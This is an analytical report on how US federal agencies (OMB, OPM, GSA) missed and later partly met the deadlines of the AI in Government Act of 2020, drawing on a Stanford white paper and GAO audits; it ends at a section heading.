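# Christie Lawrence on the Delayed Implementation of the AI in Government Act of 2020

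## What the Act required, from whom and by when

The AI in Government Act of 2020, enacted on 27 December 2020, is a US law on how federal agencies use artificial intelligence. In December 2022, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel E. Ho of Stanford University reported that the government had carried out none of the duties for which the Act set a deadline.

They published the finding in *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), a white paper from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. They went through three legal instruments, requirement by requirement, and looked for public evidence that agencies had done what each one demanded. The Act had the worst record of the three. The other two were executive orders, which are directions from the president to the executive branch. Executive Order 13859 (2019) promoted American leadership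 in AI through research, technical standards and workforce training, and directed agencies with regulatory powers over AI to file plans. Executive Order 13960 (2020) set principles for trustworthy AI in government and directed agencies to compile inventories of their AI uses.

Lawrence, the first author, had worked on the staff of the National Security Commission on AI, a temporary advisory body that Congress set up in 2018. Cui was a Stanford law student. Ho, a Stanford law professor, had co-written *Government by Algorithm* (2020), a survey of AI in federal agencies that a Senate committee cited in arguing for this bill. The three produced the findings together and returned to the subject in an August 2023 conference paper, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*.

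### Why three offices

The Act concerns the AI that agencies buy, build and run for themselves, and does not regulate companies. Congress divided the work among three offices that already served the rest of the government.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is part of the Executive Office of the President. Riccard and Brass (2023), in *Office of Management and Budget (OMB)*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service, write that it prepares the president's budget proposal and oversees executive agencies. Its management work includes procurement and information technology, and it can issue guidance that binds agencies. OMB was therefore the obvious choice if Congress wanted to give every agency head the same instructions on AI.

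The General Services Administration (GSA) provides shared services to other agencies, including technical help. Three weeks before the Act became law, Congress had written GSA's Centers of Excellence into law. The programme helps agencies modernise their technology and charges them for the help. AI was one of the programme's subjects.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets federal job classifications and hiring policy. Its basic unit of classification is the occupational series, a coded category of positions with similar work and qualification requirements. Accounting, for example, is series 0510, according to the Maryland Department of Labor's *Office of Personnel Management (OPM) Terminology for Federal Jobs*, and computer science is 1550. Agencies use the codes to classify, advertise and count positions. Without a code or other agreed label for AI work, an agency that employs machine-learning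 specialists under several series has no easy way to count them.

In its report on the bill, *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2020), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs noted that no official data on the government's AI workforce existed and that experts were reportedly in short supply. It also drew on a White House summit of September 2019, where 175 people from government, industry and universities discussed AI in federal agencies. Participants concluded that centres of excellence could spread expertise between agencies and that wider adoption would need a skilled workforce. The committee hoped for savings from AI but was concerned about bias and about systems that cannot explain their decisions.

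### From bill to law

Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the Senate bill on 8 May 2019 with sponsors from both parties. Representatives Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, and Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a House bill the same day, according to their press release, *Reps. McNerney and Meadows Introduce Legislation to Advance Federal Government's AI Adoption* (2019), available on Vote Smart.

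The Senate committee considered its bill on 6 November 2019 and adopted a rewritten version by voice vote. The U.S. Senate's *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2020) contains both versions, and the final statute differs from them in several ways that are relevant to what happened later.

| Provision | As introduced, May 2019 | Committee version, November 2019 | As enacted, December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
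| OMB's memorandum to agencies | No deadline | 270 days | 270 days |
| OPM's workforce tasks | 180 days | One year | 18 months |
| OPM's forecasts of hiring needs | None | Three-year and ten-year | Two-year and five-year |
| Life of the AI Center of Excellence | Five years | Ten years | Five years |
| GSA's account of the centre to Congress | Annual report | Annual briefing | None |

OPM gained time at each stage, while its list of tasks grew. Congress lost its yearly review of the centre. The final text also dropped the original bill's advisory board, which would have had seats for industry, universities and civil liberties groups, and its single public website, where GSA would have collected every agency's governance plan. Each agency instead posts its plan on its own site, so anyone who wants to know how many have complied has to check each one.

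The House passed its bill by voice vote on 14 September 2020, and by then the operative text matched what Congress later enacted. In the debate, which takes up three pages of the Congressional Record's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, argued that the 2019 order had not gone far enough to hold agencies accountable for their AI tools, and that the bill would. McNerney described it as having three parts: a pool of experts at GSA, governance plans from the agencies, and a new occupational series to make AI specialists easier to recruit. (The text was looser on the last point, since OPM could choose to revise an existing series.)

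The bill reached the Senate calendar the next day and stayed there. McNerney was still promoting it at a conference on 23 October, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Its AI provisions became law instead as title I of division U of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021, which combined the year's government funding with pandemic relief. The law firm Holland & Knight (2020) put the package at $2.3 trillion and 5,593 pages; both chambers passed it on 21 December, hours after members first saw the text. Olson and Colvin (2020), in *Trump signs COVID relief bill, averts government shutdown*, reported for the Associated Press that President Trump hesitated for several days over the size of the relief payments before signing on Sunday, 27 December. Every deadline in the AI in Government Act runs from that date.

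### Section 103: the AI Center of Excellence

The Act's text now stands as a note in the U.S. Code's *Public Buildings, Property, and Works* title. Its first operative section creates the AI Center of Excellence, a programme within GSA to help agencies adopt AI and become more competent and consistent in using it. "Creates" overstates the novelty. GSA had opened a centre of that name in October 2019, in response to the pending bill, so in practice Congress wrote an existing programme into law and gave it seven duties:

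- to convene people from agencies, industry, federal laboratories, nonprofits and universities regularly to discuss developments in AI;
- to collect information about agencies' AI programmes and pilots and publish it on a public website;
- to advise GSA's head, OMB and agencies on acquiring and using AI;
- to help agencies apply federal data policies to their AI applications;
- to consult the agencies that run AI programmes or set standards, such as the Departments of Defense, Commerce and Energy;
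- to advise OMB on policy for agencies' use of AI;
- to advise the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on research and national investment in AI.

None of the seven duties has a deadline. They describe continuing work, some of it only "as needed". It is far easier for an outsider to check that the centre exists and holds meetings than to judge whether its advice is good.

The Act required GSA to provide the centre with the necessary staff and resources. "To the maximum extent practicable", GSA was to use its own employees, including those of its other centres of excellence, and people on loan from other agencies. It could also bring in fellows from universities, think tanks, nonprofits and industry. The committee's version, which the Congressional Budget Office estimated would cost about $2 million a year, expressly allowed GSA to hire temporary employees for the centre, but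 the enacted text does not. The Act authorises no money for GSA or the other two offices.

Section 103 also has an expiry date of 27 December 2025, five years after enactment. The expiry clause covers only the centre, and OMB's and OPM's duties have no time limit of this kind.

### Section 104: OMB's memorandum and the agency plans

The Act's central requirement was that OMB send a memorandum to the head of each agency, written in coordination with the Office of Science and Technology Policy and in consultation with GSA. Congress required the memorandum to include four things.

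The memorandum had to inform agencies' policies on acquiring and using AI, and identify the responsibilities of the officials who manage it. It also had to recommend ways to remove barriers to using AI while protecting civil liberties, civil rights, and economic and national security. It had to set out best practices for finding, assessing and reducing discriminatory effects and unintended consequences, including policies to identify the data that agencies use to train AI systems and the data that those systems analyse. Finally, it had to include a template for the agency plans.

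OMB had to publish a draft of the document for public comment within 180 days of enactment, to help secure public trust. The final version was due 270 days after enactment, which left 90 days to collect and read comments and revise the draft.

Once OMB issued the memorandum, every agency head had 180 days to submit a plan for following it to OMB and publish that plan online. An agency that did not use AI and did not expect to could file a written determination saying so instead. Congress took its definition of "agency" from a records-management statute that covers independent regulators as well as cabinet departments, so the duty applied even to small commissions with few technical staff. The definition of AI, which Congress took from a 2018 defence law, is also broad. It includes systems that learn from data and improve with experience, which makes it harder for an agency to say truthfully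 that it uses none.

OMB also had to update the memorandum within two years of issuing it, and every two years after that for ten years. Each update starts a new 180-day period for agency plans. If OMB had issued the memorandum on time, the first update would have been due by 23 September 2023.

Under this design, a delay at OMB also delays the agencies. Their deadline runs from the release of OMB's memorandum, which also contains the template for their plans. While OMB was late, no agency could breach its own duty to file a plan, and the public could not see one.

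### Section 105: OPM's count of the AI workforce

Within 18 months, OPM had to identify the key skills and competencies that AI positions require, and then establish an occupational series for positions whose primary duties relate to AI or update an existing one. It also had to estimate how many federal employees held AI-related positions at each agency, and use that estimate to forecast how many each agency would need in two years and in five.

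A headcount requires some agreement on what an AI position is, and the forecasts start from the headcount. Congress required OPM to do the headcount only "to the extent appropriate", but attached no such qualifier to the forecasts.

Before any of this, OPM had to send the Senate and House oversight committees, within 120 days, a comprehensive plan with a timeline for completing the four tasks. The plan was the first document due under the Act and the only one an agency had to submit to Congress.

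### The deadlines

Counting from 27 December 2020 gives these dates:

| Duty | Responsible | Time allowed | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and timeline for the workforce tasks, sent to Congress | OPM | 120 days from enactment | 26 April 2021 |
| Draft memorandum for public comment | OMB | 180 days from enactment | 25 June 2021 |
| Final memorandum | OMB | 270 days from enactment | 23 September 2021 |
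| Agency plans, or determinations that an agency does not use AI | Each agency | 180 days from the memorandum | 22 March 2022, had OMB been on time |
| Skills, occupational series, headcount and forecasts | OPM | 18 months from enactment | 27 June 2022 |

The authors call a duty to produce a stated result by a stated date a "time-boxed requirement". Their dates are up to a month later than those in the table because the tracker behind the white paper counts from January 2021. The difference doesn't affect their findings, because they checked in November 2022, months after the last deadline on either count.

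On 23 December 2022, three days after the white paper was published, the Advancing American AI Act became law as part of that year's defence bill. It directed OMB to consider several things "when developing the guidance required under section 104(a)" of the 2020 Act, including the principles in the 2020 order and recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI, where Lawrence had worked. That guidance was by then fifteen months overdue.

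## What the authors found in November 2022

The authors extracted every instruction to a federal body from the Act and the two orders. These instructions usually state that an agency "shall" do something, such as budget, consider, review or publish. This gave the authors 45 duties to score, six of them from the Act. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) describes the procedure, which they also used for the white paper.

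The authors sorted the duties into three types. Time-boxed requirements have a stated date. Open-ended requirements call for a definite action but set no date for it. Ongoing requirements have neither a deadline nor a concrete product. Time-boxed requirements were generally easy to check, but the authors often could not tell whether the others had been met, because the law set no date, did not require the agency to publish anything, or both.

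They then searched public sources by hand, from late October to mid-November 2022, and rated each duty as implemented, not implemented or not known. They relied on public material because the three instruments require public reporting. Where a duty was ambiguous, they assumed that officials were taking the necessary steps, or at least trying to.

The authors did not mark agencies down for lateness. An interagency committee delivered a report on cloud computing for AI research about 16 months after its deadline, and the authors still counted that duty as implemented. A rating of "not implemented" meant that the deadline had passed and the authors had found no sign that the agency had done the work.

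### The ratings

These are the Act's six lines, with the due dates as the authors calculated them:

| Duty | Section | Due | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA creates the AI Center of Excellence | 103 | No date | Implemented |
| The centre carries out its seven duties | 103 | No date | Not known |
| OMB issues its memorandum to agencies | 104 | October 2021 | Not implemented |
| Agencies publish their plans | 104 | April 2022 | Not implemented |
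| OPM sends Congress its plan for the workforce tasks | 105 | May 2021 | Not implemented |
| OPM completes the workforce tasks | 105 | July 2022 | Not implemented |

All four duties with a date failed. OMB's draft memorandum, which had a deadline of its own, has no separate line.

For all three instruments together, the authors rated 27 percent of the duties as implemented, 58 percent as not known and 16 percent as not implemented. Their percentages for each instrument correspond to these counts:

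| Instrument | Duties | Implemented | Not known | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order | 23 | 9 (39%) | 13 (57%) | 1 (4%) |
| 2020 order | 16 | 2 (13%) | 12 (75%) | 2 (13%) |
| The Act | 6 | 1 (17%) | 1 (17%) | 4 (67%) |
| All three | 45 | 12 (27%) | 26 (58%) | 7 (16%) |

The Act contained six of the 45 duties but four of the seven that the authors rated as not implemented, the worst record by that measure. The 2020 order had a slightly lower share of duties implemented, but the authors could not determine what had happened to three-quarters of its duties. Agencies met duties with deadlines and specific products at a higher rate under each of the two orders than under the Act.

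The text and the percentages disagree on one number. Lawrence and colleagues write that agencies had implemented 11 of the 45 duties, "or roughly 27 percent", but 11 of 45 is 24 percent, and 11, 26 and 7 add up to only 44. The percentages require 12. In a footnote, the authors explain that they left one duty in the 2020 order out of the count because its deadline had not yet passed. That does not account for the difference, since nobody had carried out that duty either, and leaving it out cannot change the number implemented. Twelve appears to be the right figure. The discrepancy doesn't affect the Act's six lines. (In their abstract the authors use a looser phrase, "fewer than 40 percent", which is true but well above the actual result.)

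The authors also examined two duties that the orders gave to many agencies. They found plans for regulating AI from only five of 41 agencies, and found no AI inventory for 168 of 220 agencies and sub-agencies.

### OMB: no memorandum, so no agency plans

By November 2022 OMB had issued neither the draft memorandum nor the final one. The final version was then 14 months late.

OMB had, however, issued a different memorandum on AI, M-21-06, on 17 November 2020, less than six weeks before the Act became law. It is easy to confuse with the one the Act required because it also came with a template and told agencies to publish plans to "achieve consistency" with it. But M-21-06 carried out a duty in the 2019 order and covered how agencies should regulate AI, with ten principles for doing so and a list of alternatives to regulation. Section 104 of the Act concerned the AI that agencies buy and use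 themselves, including how to find and reduce discriminatory effects, so M-21-06 could not satisfy it.

The history of M-21-06 also gives some idea of how long such a document takes to produce. OMB asked for public comments on a draft in January 2020 and published the final version ten months later, about 16 months after the order's deadline. The Act allowed 90 days between the draft and the final version.

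OMB had also missed a related duty in the 2020 order, which was to publish a roadmap of the AI policy guidance it intended to write or revise. Lawrence and colleagues considered whether the government's 2021 action plan for federal data could count as the roadmap, since it contains four milestones on AI. They decided it could not, because the plan does not mention the policy documents the order refers to.

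With no memorandum, there were no agency plans under the Act either. Some agencies still had their own AI policies. The Department of Health and Human Services had published an AI strategy and a playbook on trustworthy AI in 2021, and the Department of Veterans Affairs had also published a strategy. The missing plans therefore show only that the Act's system for collecting and comparing such policies had not started.

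Separate evidence about the memorandum comes from Congress. Rob Portman of Ohio, a sponsor of the bill and the senior Republican on the Senate committee that had handled it, wrote to OMB's director, Shalanda Young, to ask for an update. He wrote that agencies were continuing to deploy AI systems and that the value of those systems was in doubt without OMB's guidance, which he urged OMB to issue "swiftly". The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee published the full letter in a press release, *Portman Presses OMB on Implementation of AI in Government Act*, and said that OMB had not yet issued the guidance.

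Portman's letter almost certainly dates from 22 December 2022. An article about it on the trade news site ExecutiveGov, *Sen. Rob Portman Urges OMB to Issue Guidance on Federal Use* (Edwards, 2024), is dated 24 June 2024, but Portman must have written the letter earlier. He left the Senate in January 2023, and the letter described the Act's second anniversary, 27 December 2022, as approaching. Edwards also reported that the committee had announced the letter on a Thursday, and the last Thursday before the anniversary was 22 December.

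Stanford HAI had published the white paper two days earlier. Portman cited only the statute and did not mention the white paper, though the timing suggests a connection. His letter supports the authors' finding on OMB, and he was in a better position than they were because his committee could question OMB directly.

### OPM: no occupational series and no estimate of the workforce

OPM had completed neither of its two tasks on the authors' list. The authors found no occupational series for AI, no estimate of how many AI specialists agencies had or would need, and no sign of the plan that OPM was required to send to Congress. The government therefore still lacked official data on its AI workforce, roughly as the Senate committee had found in 2020.

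Lawrence and colleagues describe OPM's duty as creating an AI occupational series, although OPM could also update an existing one. A search for a new series could in principle miss a revision to an existing one, such as the computer science series. Even with such a revision, OPM would still have had to produce the headcount and the forecasts.

### GSA: a centre that predated the Act

The authors rated only one of the Act's duties as implemented, the creation of the AI Center of Excellence, and GSA had done that before the Act became law. On 25 September 2019 GSA announced a partnership with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's AI office, and mentioned its plans for an AI centre of its own (GSA, 2019). On 8 October Anil Cheriyan, the director of GSA's Technology Transformation Services, said at a GSA event that AI would join the Centers of Excellence programme (Federal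 Times, 2019). According to *Anil Cheriyan* (Edwards, 2019), AI was the programme's sixth subject.

GSA had therefore created the centre about 14 months before Congress required it to. The rating is correct, because the Act called for a centre and there was one, but it is weak evidence that the Act had any effect. The authors found no completed duty that was clearly a response to the Act.

The centre's seven duties share a single line, and the authors could not establish how much of this work GSA had done. They found a guide to AI for government agencies, a community of practice, a toolkit on AI governance and three published articles. The guide and the toolkit relate to the duty to advise agencies on acquiring and using AI.

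The community of practice only partly fits the Act's duty to bring people together. Babitch (2019) announced it on 5 November 2019 in *GSA Launches Artificial Intelligence Community of Practice*, so it too predates the Act. Cheriyan had described it the month before as a place where government employees could meet to solve technology problems, but the Act required the centre to convene people from industry, federal laboratories, nonprofits and universities as well.

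Other duties would leave little public trace even if GSA carried them out well. The centre was supposed to advise OMB on AI policy and the White House science office on research, and it could do either in meetings and internal papers. "Not known" was a fair rating for the line as a whole, though the line also includes duties that an outsider could check, such as publishing information about agencies' AI programmes on a website.

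### Problems with the scoring

The rating for agency plans is the easiest to dispute. The authors' deadline of April 2022 assumes that OMB issued its memorandum on time, which it did not. Agency plans were due 180 days after the memorandum, so no agency was yet late in November 2022. OMB's failure to issue the memorandum on time therefore led to two of the Act's four adverse ratings.

The authors excluded a duty in the 2020 order from their totals because its deadline had not passed. It would have been better to exclude the agency plans by the same reasoning. The public would still have had no plans to read, but it would have been clearer that OMB was responsible.

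The rating of OPM's plan has a different weakness. The Act required OPM to send the plan to two congressional committees but not to publish anything, so the plan's absence from public sources is poor evidence that OPM never wrote it. The authors were more cautious in similar cases under the orders. For instance, the 2020 order told OPM to write a report on using staff rotations between agencies to spread AI expertise, and to share it with interagency bodies. The authors listed the status of that duty as uncertain. A plan sent to Congress is just as hard for an outsider to find, and their rule of resolving ambiguity in the agency's favour would also suggest a rating of "not known".

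OPM may not have sent the plan, since none of the work the plan was supposed to schedule had appeared by November 2022. OPM could also have sent the plan and then failed to follow it. Portman's committee was one of the two that should have received the plan, but his letter does not show whether it did, because he asked only about OMB's guidance and did not mention OPM.

OPM's other line gives a single rating to the four workforce tasks of section 105(a), so it cannot show partial progress. OPM might have finished the work on skills and still failed the line. The evidence is also stronger for some tasks than for others. Agencies can't use an occupational series they can't see, so if nobody can find one, it almost certainly doesn't exist. But a headcount or a forecast could be in OPM's files, since the Act did not expressly require OPM to publish either.

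With only six lines, decisions like these move the percentages a long way. The table recalculates the Act's results under different rules:

| Rule | Implemented | Not known | Not implemented | Share not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' ratings | 1 | 1 | 4 | 67% |
| Leave out agency plans as not yet due | 1 | 1 | 3 | 60% |
| Also rate OPM's plan as not known | 1 | 2 | 2 | 40% |
| Authors' ratings, but count OPM's four workforce tasks separately | 1 | 1 | 7 | 78% |
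| Authors' ratings, but count the centre's seven duties separately | 1 | 7 | 4 | 33% |

The share of duties not implemented ranges from a third to more than three-quarters, depending on how one divides the text, so the 67 percent figure deserves little weight. The Act still compares badly with the two orders however its duties are counted, although a strict comparison would require dividing the orders' duties in the same way. Even on the most lenient count, OMB had no memorandum and OPM had not finished its set of workforce tasks well after both were due.

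Lawrence and colleagues accept that agencies may have been doing more than they could see from public sources. They argue that so many missed deadlines, in a field that moves as fast as AI, still show severe limits in the government's efforts. They add that the difficulty of finding out is informative, because many of these duties were meant to let the public see what agencies were doing.

This is a good answer for OMB's memorandum and the agency plans. The Act required OMB to publish its draft and agencies to post their plans, so if a diligent search finds nothing, the publication requirement has not been met, even if a document exists. The answer is poor for OPM's plan to Congress because public sources cannot establish whether OPM missed that deadline, and the authors cannot defend their reliance on those sources by assuming that it did.

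The other objection is that the totals treat every duty as equal, so an instruction to consider something counts as much as an instruction to write policy for the whole government. The authors agree that some duties matter more than others, and they published their line-by-line results so that readers could apply their own weights. They also argue that weighting would not make the government's record look good, because some of the most important duties were not done. They are right about the Act, because the memorandum was its central requirement and the only duty they could confirm as done was one that GSA had completed in 2019.

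## What the agencies did after the report

OMB issued its memorandum in March 2024, and agencies began publishing plans that autumn. OPM finished most of its workforce tasks in 2023 and 2024, but it had still not produced an occupational series by July 2025, when auditors last checked.

| Duty | Due | Done | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPM's plan for Congress | 26 April 2021 | December 2021 | 7 to 8 months |
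| OMB's draft memorandum | 25 June 2021 | 1 November 2023 | 28 months |
| OMB's final memorandum | 23 September 2021 | 28 March 2024, without the template | 30 months |
| OPM's list of AI skills | 27 June 2022 | July 2023 | 12 to 13 months |
| OPM's headcount and forecasts | 27 June 2022 | Between September 2023 and May 2024 | 14 to 23 months |
| OPM's occupational series | 27 June 2022 | Not done by July 2025 | More than 36 months |

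The table doesn't include the agency plans because their deadline depended on when OMB acted. The first plans were due on 24 September 2024, about 30 months later than they would have been if OMB had been on time.

### GAO's audit of 2023

Many of these dates come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. For *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 12 December 2023, GAO checked the offices with government-wide AI duties and 23 large civilian agencies. Its review overlapped with the white paper, but its auditors could also question officials and examine agencies' own documents.

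This access showed that one of the white paper's ratings was wrong. The authors had found no sign of the plan that OPM owed Congress and rated it as not implemented, but OPM had sent it in December 2021, almost a year before they looked. They did not mark agencies down for lateness, so by their own rules the duty counted as implemented. Their finding that agencies had met none of the four duties with deadlines was also wrong, since OPM had met one of them late.

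The plan set out six phases of work between fiscal years 2021 and 2023. Fiscal year 2023 began in October 2022, three months after the deadline for the workforce tasks, so OPM seems to have planned to miss that deadline.

GAO agreed with the white paper on most other points. It rated OMB's memorandum as not implemented and the creation of the AI Center of Excellence as implemented. It gave OPM partial credit for the workforce tasks because OPM had produced its list of skills by then. GAO was more lenient than the white paper about the agency plans, noting that agencies could not write plans to follow guidance that OMB had not issued.

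Two of GAO's 35 recommendations to 19 agencies concerned the Act. GAO recommended that OMB issue the guidance with everything section 104 required, including the template for agency plans, and OMB agreed. It also recommended that OPM complete the series, the headcount and the forecasts. OPM agreed only in part because it had doubts about the series.

### OMB's memorandum

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe and trustworthy development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Two days later OMB published Young's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) as draft guidance for public comment. GAO described the draft as a response to the order. OMB had told GAO it was working on the Act's requirements, but gave no date for finishing. The order is much more likely to have prompted the draft than the white paper, which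 had come out ten months earlier.

OMB issued the final version on 28 March 2024 as memorandum M-24-10, 148 days after the draft. The Act had allowed 90 days between the two. Only about two months of the 30-month delay therefore arose during consultation and revision, and the rest arose before OMB published the draft.

Young (2024) required every agency to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days. Most agencies also had to list their AI uses at least once a year, and the largest had to write a strategy for using AI responsibly. Agencies had to follow minimum practices when they used AI that affected people's safety or rights.

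OMB indirectly presented M-24-10 as the memorandum Congress had asked for. Young described it as "consistent with" the Act and cited section 104 in a footnote. Another footnote lists the Act, Executive Order 14110 and the Advancing American AI Act as the three instruments "directing the publication of this memorandum". The instructions on agency plans cite section 104(c) and (d).

M-24-10 also applied to independent regulatory agencies, which Executive Order 14110 left out, because the Act's definition of an agency includes them. In its reply to public comments, OMB (2024) explained that it had taken the memorandum's definition of AI from the Act as well. One commenter had complained that this definition was too narrow and did not match the order's.

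M-24-10 still lacked one of the four things Congress had required, a template for agency plans. Young wrote only that OMB "will provide templates". GAO reported on its web page for the 2023 audit that by May 2024 OMB had met most of the requirement but had not given agencies a template, so GAO left its recommendation open.

### The replacement of M-24-10

M-24-10 lasted just over a year. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 and ordered a revision of OMB's guidance. On 3 April 2025 OMB's new director, Russell Vought, issued M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which replaced M-24-10.

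The revocation did not affect the Act, which still required OMB to have guidance in place. Vought acknowledged this more directly than Young had, in a footnote to M-25-21 that cites the Act, "which required the issuance of this memorandum". The memo's instructions on agency plans repeat those of M-24-10 almost word for word, including the promise of templates. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* also describes the new guidance as similar to the old.

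M-25-21 does, however, put more weight on speed and on removing internal restrictions, and it replaces the categories of safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI with a single category, "high-impact AI". A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

Agencies had a year to document the minimum practices for these uses, such as testing before deployment and a written impact assessment, and had to stop any use that fell short. Chief AI officers can waive individual practices, and small, temporary pilots are exempt under certain conditions. The impact assessment has to describe any information in the data about legally protected groups, which relates to discrimination, one of the subjects Congress had singled out in section 104.

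Congress had also told OMB to update its guidance every two years. If M-24-10 was the original memorandum, M-25-21 was an update that came almost a year early, and the next is due in March 2028. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts from M-25-21 instead and puts the next deadline at 3 April 2027. Under either schedule, no update was due in December 2026.

On 11 December 2025, OMB issued another AI memorandum, M-26-04, titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It follows a separate executive order, from July 2025, on ideological neutrality in the AI models that agencies buy, and it did not replace M-25-21. No other memorandum on the White House list between December 2025 and mid-April 2026 had AI in its title.

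Agencies also continued to sort AI uses by risk in 2026. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), published that August, reported OPM's advice that using AI to help evaluate job applicants probably fell outside the category that requires more risk management. If agencies follow this reading, much of the AI used in federal hiring will not be subject to the stricter practices.

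In March 2026, GAO also found the guidance insufficient, reporting that OMB should do more about the privacy risks of agencies' AI (Setty, 2026, *GAO Says OMB Should Give More AI Privacy Guidance*).

### The agency plans

The first plans appeared around their due date. The Small Business Administration's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) was online by 2 October 2024. M-25-21 then started a new 180-day period, so agencies owed a second set of plans by 30 September 2025.

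FedScoop, a news site on government technology, searched for the second set of plans and found roughly 20 across 22 agencies. It also found 14 of the separate AI strategies that M-25-21 required from the largest agencies. The plans showed that some agencies were further along than others with their high-impact uses. Many of the obstacles the agencies described were not new.

The Act covers small commissions and independent regulators as well as the two dozen largest agencies. Twenty plans would be a fair result for the largest agencies alone, but FedScoop's count gives little idea of how many of the others complied. No single website had all the plans, so reporters had to search agency by agency.

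GSA's plan, for example, is dated 30 September, the day it was due (Whitman, 2025, *AI strategies and compliance plan*). The plan names the offices represented on GSA's two AI oversight bodies and explains how the agency compiles its inventory, starting with a yearly request to every office. The accompanying strategy identifies face matching on Login.gov, a government sign-in service, as a high-impact use that requires additional testing, human review and continuous monitoring.

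The plan also commits GSA to a new internal directive on AI by 29 December 2025, OMB's deadline for revising such policies, which falls 270 days after M-25-21. Outsiders can check whether GSA meets that commitment, but it is harder for them to check the plan's many general statements, such as that GSA "ensures that AI adoption progresses responsibly and strategically". A plan can show that an agency has assigned people and set up procedures, but not that the procedures work.

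GSA's plan also contains the best available evidence about OMB's missing template. Many of the plan's headings are instructions, such as "Describe your agency's process for soliciting and collecting AI use cases". GSA is unlikely to have written these for itself, so OMB had almost certainly supplied a template by September 2025, four years after the Act required one.

GAO's records do not yet reflect this. In its September 2025 report, GAO counted four of its 35 recommendations as implemented by July. One concerned OMB's roadmap of AI policy, two staff rotations at OPM, and the fourth was for the Department of Transportation. The two recommendations on the Act were still open. However, GAO's information about OMB may have been out of date, because OMB officials declined to meet the auditors and did not comment on the draft.

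### OPM's workforce tasks

In July 2023, OPM and the White House science office produced OPM's list of general and technical competencies for AI work, completing the first of OPM's four workforce tasks. In September 2023, GAO found that OPM had not done the other three: the occupational series, the headcount and the forecasts.

OPM officials gave GAO two reasons for the delay. They argued that a single AI series, or several variants of one, would not suit agencies because AI work occurs in many occupations. They also said they had postponed their decision on the series until the last quarter of fiscal year 2023 because of competing legislative priorities. Because the headcount was to follow the study of AI occupations, delaying the study also delayed the headcount and the forecasts.

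At a hearing on 17 January 2024, Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on government technology, compared OPM unfavourably with the Defense Department. She said Congress had asked OPM three years earlier to identify gaps in AI talent and create a job series, and added, "It has done neither. We're still waiting." MeriTalk, which reported on the hearing, noted that OPM had by then delivered the competencies, just over a year late.

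The next month OPM surveyed federal employees who did AI work. Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* reported that OPM wanted to validate the competencies it had already identified and turn them into a model for hiring, career development and performance management. The survey came soon after Mace's criticism, but OPM had begun this work before the hearing.

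OPM also told Nextgov/FCW that it had completed the headcount and forecasts. Two months earlier, GAO had written that OPM had given it no documents showing this, but by May 2024 GAO accepted that both existed. OPM does not appear to have published them, so the public still has no official figure for the size of the government's AI workforce.

For the remaining requirement, the occupational series, OPM decided to issue a guide that would help agencies recognise AI work, classify the positions involved and judge whether applicants were qualified. OPM maintained in its February memo to agencies that the guide would meet the Act's requirements.

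There is a reasonable practical case for a guide. A statistician at one agency and an engineer at another may both work mainly on machine learning, and moving them into a common series could separate them from colleagues who do otherwise similar work. But the Act required a new or updated series, and guidance on how to use the existing ones provides neither. A guide also does less than a new series would to help agencies count their AI positions.

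GAO did not accept the guide as a substitute. In May 2024 it credited OPM with the headcount and forecast but noted that OPM had neither established nor updated a series, and the recommendation was still open in July 2025. OPM did do other work on AI hiring, and GAO rated its hiring tasks under Executive Order 14110 as fully implemented. If OPM had still not created or updated a series by December 2026, it was then more than four years late.

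### The AI Center of Excellence after its expiry date

GAO's 2023 audit provided some of the information about the centre that Lawrence and her co-authors had been unable to find. The auditors confirmed that the centre had held government-wide events, hosted working groups and published a monthly newsletter. GSA's related AI Community of Practice had about 1,200 members from 60 agencies by October 2023. This is reasonable evidence that the centre fulfilled its duty to bring people together, at least within government. However, GAO did not rate the seven duties separately, and its rating of "implemented" covered only the centre's creation.

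The centre was still active shortly before section 103 expired. In its plan of September 2025 GSA credited the centre and the Community of Practice with a government-wide training series, which had separate tracks for technical staff, procurement staff and managers. (Elsewhere the plan calls the centre the "AI Community of Excellence", presumably by mistake.)

There is no firm evidence that Congress extended section 103 beyond 27 December 2025, or that GSA closed the centre or continued the programme under another name after that date. Expiry would have ended GSA's obligation to run the centre, but GSA had opened it without the Act and did not need the Act's authority to keep it open.

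GSA had another legal basis for some of the work. The law on its wider Centers of Excellence programme, which is next to the Act in the U.S. Code, covers help with AI and does not expire until 3 December 2027. It requires an annual report to the same two congressional committees that received OPM's plan, which is more reporting than the Act required of the AI centre.

By 2025 GSA had also launched USAi, a shared platform on which agencies can test and use AI models from several companies. It serves one of the centre's purposes by making AI easier for agencies to adopt, but as a software service it cannot replace a group of advisers. Neither USAi nor the wider programme is legally required to convene outside experts, publish information about agencies' AI projects or advise the White House on research. GSA's own obligation to do those things ended in December 2025 unless Congress renewed section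 103.

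## Did weak leadership and capacity cause the delays?

The best explanation for OMB's late memorandum is that the government's top leaders gave it low priority, because OMB met its deadline once the president set one. The evidence that OMB and OPM lacked money or staff is much weaker. OPM failed to produce an occupational series largely because it thought a series was the wrong tool.

### The authors' argument

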